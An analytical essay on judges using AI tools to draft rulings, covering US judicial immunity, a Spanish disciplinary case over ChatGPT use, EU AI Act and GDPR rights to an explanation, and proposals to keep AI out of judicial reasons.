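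The federal judge, Gloria Navarro, dismissed the lawsuit in August 2026. Reason published the central passage of the decision. Navarro assumed for the sake of argument that the allegation was true but still held that the state judge was immune, because issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, the dispute concerned a case before that judge, and nobody alleged that the events took place outside chambers. Immunity depended on the kind of act, not on how the judge reached the ruling, so even a complete log proving delegation would not have prevented the dismissal.

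The man's argument has some force, because it seems odd to protect the exercise of judgement when nobody exercised any. But US courts have long defined judicial acts broadly. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the Supreme Court granted immunity to an Indiana judge who had approved a mother's request to have her 15-year-old daughter sterilised, without holding a hearing or notifying the girl. If an allegation of AI use could defeat immunity, any losing party could make one, and judges would have to reveal their deliberations to refute it. Immunity is supposed to end a lawsuit before that happens.

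Eugene Volokh, commenting on the decision, points out that the man can still raise the complaint on appeal in the state courts or in disciplinary proceedings. A disciplinary body can look more closely at what a judge did, and a Spanish case shows what such a body has to prove.

According to apd.cat's *The CGPJ opens proceedings against a judge who used ChatGPT* (2026), a judge of a Spanish provincial court uploaded all the papers of a case to ChatGPT, drafted the judgment by asking it questions, and forgot to delete the questions. Ricardo Gonzalo Conde, the official in charge of the disciplinary file, accused the judge of evading the judicial function with a judgment that only appeared to be reasoned, and proposed a 15-day suspension and a fine of 501 euros. Prosecutors asked for the file to be closed because they saw no disciplinary offence. The disciplinary commission of the General Council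 of the Judiciary had not yet decided when apd.cat published its report on May 16, 2026.

The leftover questions are better evidence than the tool's stray sentence in the Esquel ruling, because a judge's own questions can show whether the judge asked which side should win or asked for a clearer version of a finished paragraph. But to prove that the judge evaded the judicial function, the commission would still need evidence of what happened between the tool's answer and the judge's signature.

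It would be easier to punish a judge for uploading judicial data to an unauthorised system. An instruction that the council approved on January 28, 2026 forbids this, and a log can prove it happened without anyone having to work out what the judge was thinking. The same instruction requires "critical, complete, and personal validation" of any AI-generated content in a ruling. A log can sometimes prove that the judge didn't do this either, for example if the judge signed eight seconds after the text arrived.

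Rules about conduct therefore work better as a basis for discipline than rules about influence. Some of their results are uncomfortable, since a judge who decided independently but uploaded one document would be punished, while one who delegated everything to an approved tool and waited ten minutes before signing might not be. But the alternative is to punish judges for how a tool affected their thinking, which they may not know themselves.

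### What European law entitles a defendant to know

Annulling the ruling might free the 23-year-old, and disciplining the judge might satisfy him, but he still would not know why he went to jail. European Union law contains several rights to an explanation, so we can ask what he would get if the same hearing had taken place in an EU country.

The EU's 2024 Artificial Intelligence Act treats AI systems used in the administration of justice as high-risk. Giammalva Bonfigli notes that such systems face stricter requirements on transparency, traceability and human oversight, including automatic logs. The category covers systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a set of facts. It excludes administrative aids, such as software that removes names from judgments.

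Article 86 of the Act lets people demand an explanation of a decision based on a high-risk system's output if the decision significantly affects them and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Whoever uses the system, which can be a public authority, must clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article's wording therefore covers a judge's ruling, though EU or national law may restrict the right.

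Much of the detention case could fall outside the Act. The risk score might not count as AI if it is only a table of points, because the Act targets systems that infer how to produce their output, not fixed rules that people wrote. The language model wrote the reasons after the judge had decided, so the court could answer that the detention was not based on the model's output. The Act also exempts some systems that only improve the result of finished human work. If the judge used a general chatbot on a private phone, lawyers could argue about whether its maker intended it for courts, but the defendant would first have to find out that the judge had used it.

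The Act originally set both this right and the rules for high-risk systems in courts to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for these systems to December 2027 at the latest. Whether a defendant can already use the right depends on the outcome of that proposal and on whether the postponement covers Article 86, which is in a different chapter.

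An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. It may still apply when a human judge signs the ruling. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered how much weight the automated step carried in practice, as Giammalva Bonfigli explains. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that banks used when deciding on loans. The court held that the score itself counts as the automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it.

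If the SCHUFA ruling applied to courts, a "high risk" label could count as the decision even though a judge signed the order. But SCHUFA concerned private credit. Criminal courts mostly fall under a separate EU directive on data in policing and criminal justice, which has its own limits on automated decisions. The GDPR does apply to courts in civil cases, but data protection authorities are not allowed to supervise judges acting in their judicial role. SCHUFA therefore supports an argument about judges only by analogy.

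The analogy would also raise the causal question again, because someone would have to show that the judge relied heavily on the score. The Utah and Dane County trials showed that how often judges agree with a tool is poor evidence of that reliance.

An Austrian telephone company refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025, the Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling the customer how far different data would have led to a different result might be. If the company claimed a trade secret, an authority or a court would have to see the information and weigh the interests on both sides.

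For the 23-year-old, an explanation of this kind could be that without the missed court date he would have had four points and no "high risk" label. His lawyer could then use the hospital letter to challenge the two points for the missed date. But this explains the label, not the ruling. Article 86 also requires an explanation of the system's role in the procedure, and a court could answer that the judge saw the score, weighed it with other factors and used a model to write the reasons. The court would have to rely on the judge for much of that answer. If the judge sincerely but wrongly believed the convictions had settled the case, the defendant would get a false explanation even though the court had complied in good faith.

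### Language models and law clerks

Judges already sign text that clerks wrote, and few people think those rulings are invalid. Giammalva Bonfigli uses this comparison against the argument that AI drafting takes the case away from the judge appointed by law. If careful review can make a clerk's draft the judge's own reasoning, it should be able to do the same for a model's draft.

Giammalva Bonfigli considers three differences between clerks and models. Clerks are officials whom the court can discipline and who must keep its secrets. They know the case file, which a chatbot may not have. And judges supposedly supervise clerks closely but may copy a model's text without thinking. None of these differences is decisive alone. A judge can check a model's text against the file, and some judges sign what their clerks write without reading it. The point about the file is also weaker now, since the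 Spanish judge uploaded all the papers.

Giammalva Bonfigli accepts that the differences are more persuasive together. Because a clerk is appointed, supervised, subject to discipline and can be questioned, a judge's control can at least be checked, though none of these conditions guarantees that the judge exercised it. Private use of a chatbot has no such conditions. The article proposes creating them through what it calls verifiable control. Besides the log, the notice to the parties and the signed declaration, this would require judges to verify the content, especially citations, and to remove personal data before consulting an outside system.

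The comparison omits a check that clerks provide as they write. *ARIHQ* quotes an observation by Quebec's Court of Appeal that people often discover a first impression was wrong when they try to write reasons for it. A clerk drafting the reasons still runs into that difficulty and can tell the judge that the ruling doesn't work. A model asked for reasons to detain will usually write them. Verifiable control would record that the judge read the result, but it would not restore this check.

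A judge can ask the model for the best case against the ruling and may get a franker answer than a junior clerk would give. This is a good habit, and a log would show whether the judge practiced it. But it depends on the judge asking, while a clerk can object without being asked.

Giammalva Bonfigli cites Prometea as evidence that courts and prosecutors can build control into the tools they develop. Prosecutors in Buenos Aires began developing the system in 2017 to suggest outcomes in repetitive cases, and it runs on state servers. In tests, it reached a 96% success rate after human review, and it helped staff resolve 1,000 cases in 45 days instead of 174. If success means that reviewers accepted the suggestion, however, reviewers who approved nearly everything would produce an equally high rate. Giammalva Bonfigli concedes that Prometea chooses among a limited set of options, which makes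 it easier to audit than a model that writes free text.

### Courts that demand explanations

In *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the law professor Ashley Deeks argued instead that judges should demand explanations of the algorithms they increasingly encounter in their cases, including risk scores in criminal courts. She argued that judges can work out case by case what kind of explanation each setting needs, as they have done with other new technology. Developers who expect courts to ask for explanations would then have a reason to build tools whose outputs can be explained.

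Better explanations of an AI tool may not help the judge who uses it, since the eight American judges who were given explanations ended up ignoring them. Different methods can also produce conflicting explanations, so a court that demands "an explanation" may get whichever one suits the party supplying it.

Deeks's proposal is stronger if the explanation goes to the defence. A lawyer whose client faces jail has a strong reason to find the mistaken record of a missed court date in the inputs, even if the judge never looks at them. The demand for an explanation should also come from an appeal court or a party, because a judge who trusts a tool has little reason to question it. Even then, the explanation covers only the tool's part in the ruling.

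### Whether machines face a stricter standard

Some philosophers consider demands like these unfair. John Zerilli, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and Colin Gavaghan argued in a 2019 article that people hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard of transparency. We accept reasons that describe what a judge believed and wanted, without asking for an account of events in the judge's brain. Zerilli and colleagues thought that explanations at a similar level should usually be enough for algorithms too.

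The experiments on judges support part of this argument. The federal judges who decided the war crimes appeal didn't mention the general's character in their reasons, although it may have swayed some of them. No court would annul a ruling because of that possibility. Under the trace test, a judge who used a chatbot must therefore meet a stricter standard than one who didn't.

Equal treatment could also mean asking more of judges, and evidence that their reasons are unreliable is an odd argument for accepting equally unreliable reasons from machines. Asking more of a tool than of a judge also makes practical sense. A judge's peculiar dislike of missed court dates affects the defendants in one courtroom, while the same fault in a widely used model could affect thousands. Investigators can also test a model by rerunning it, which they can't do with a judge.

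These points justify a stricter standard for testing the tool, both before courts adopt it and while they use it, but not for the validity of each ruling in which a judge used one. The hardest part of such a ruling to trace is how the judge interpreted the output, and that is no easier to trace when a clerk or a lawyer supplied the text. If courts annulled only AI-assisted rulings for this reason, judges would have a strong incentive to hide the assistance.

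### Keeping AI out of the reasoning

If judges obeyed it, a ban on AI would avoid the problem of tracing a model's part in their reasons. Bans differ in what they cover. Guidelines from the Canadian Judicial Council, which Sheehan quotes, forbid judges to delegate their decisions to an assistant or a computer program. The Spanish instruction forbids AI systems to evaluate evidence or to interpret and apply the law on their own, but it lets judges include AI-generated text that they have personally validated. In *Don’t use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision*, Blake (2026) wants decision-makers to keep AI out of their written reasons.

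A ban on AI-written reasons has two advantages. Judges have to write the reasons themselves, so a judge who can't justify a detention finds out before signing. The ban also makes sanctions simpler, because proof that a model wrote the paragraph would be enough, without showing that it influenced the judge. *ARIHQ* quotes the law professor Richard Re on another consideration, which is that readers often grant a judicial opinion full authority only if the deciding court has itself offered an adequate justification, even when a party or a commentator could have supplied one.

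Enforcement would be difficult because a careful judge can retype a model's argument, and a strict ban might move the work to private phones. The Pakistani trial also suggests that courts resolve more cases when judges have such tools, so a ban could delay hearings for defendants in jail. Sheehan himself quoted a colleague's view that courts should welcome and regulate technology that improves access to justice, not prohibit it.

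Defenders of a ban on AI-written reasons can answer that many legal duties are hard to enforce, including the duty to read the file, and that most judges follow clear rules without supervision. They are probably right, and a clear rule is easier to follow than a vague instruction to keep control "real" and "critical". But the ban covers only the last stage of the work. A judge could obey it, write every word of the detention order by hand, and still have chosen detention because of a label on the first page of the file or a summary that left out the hospital letter.
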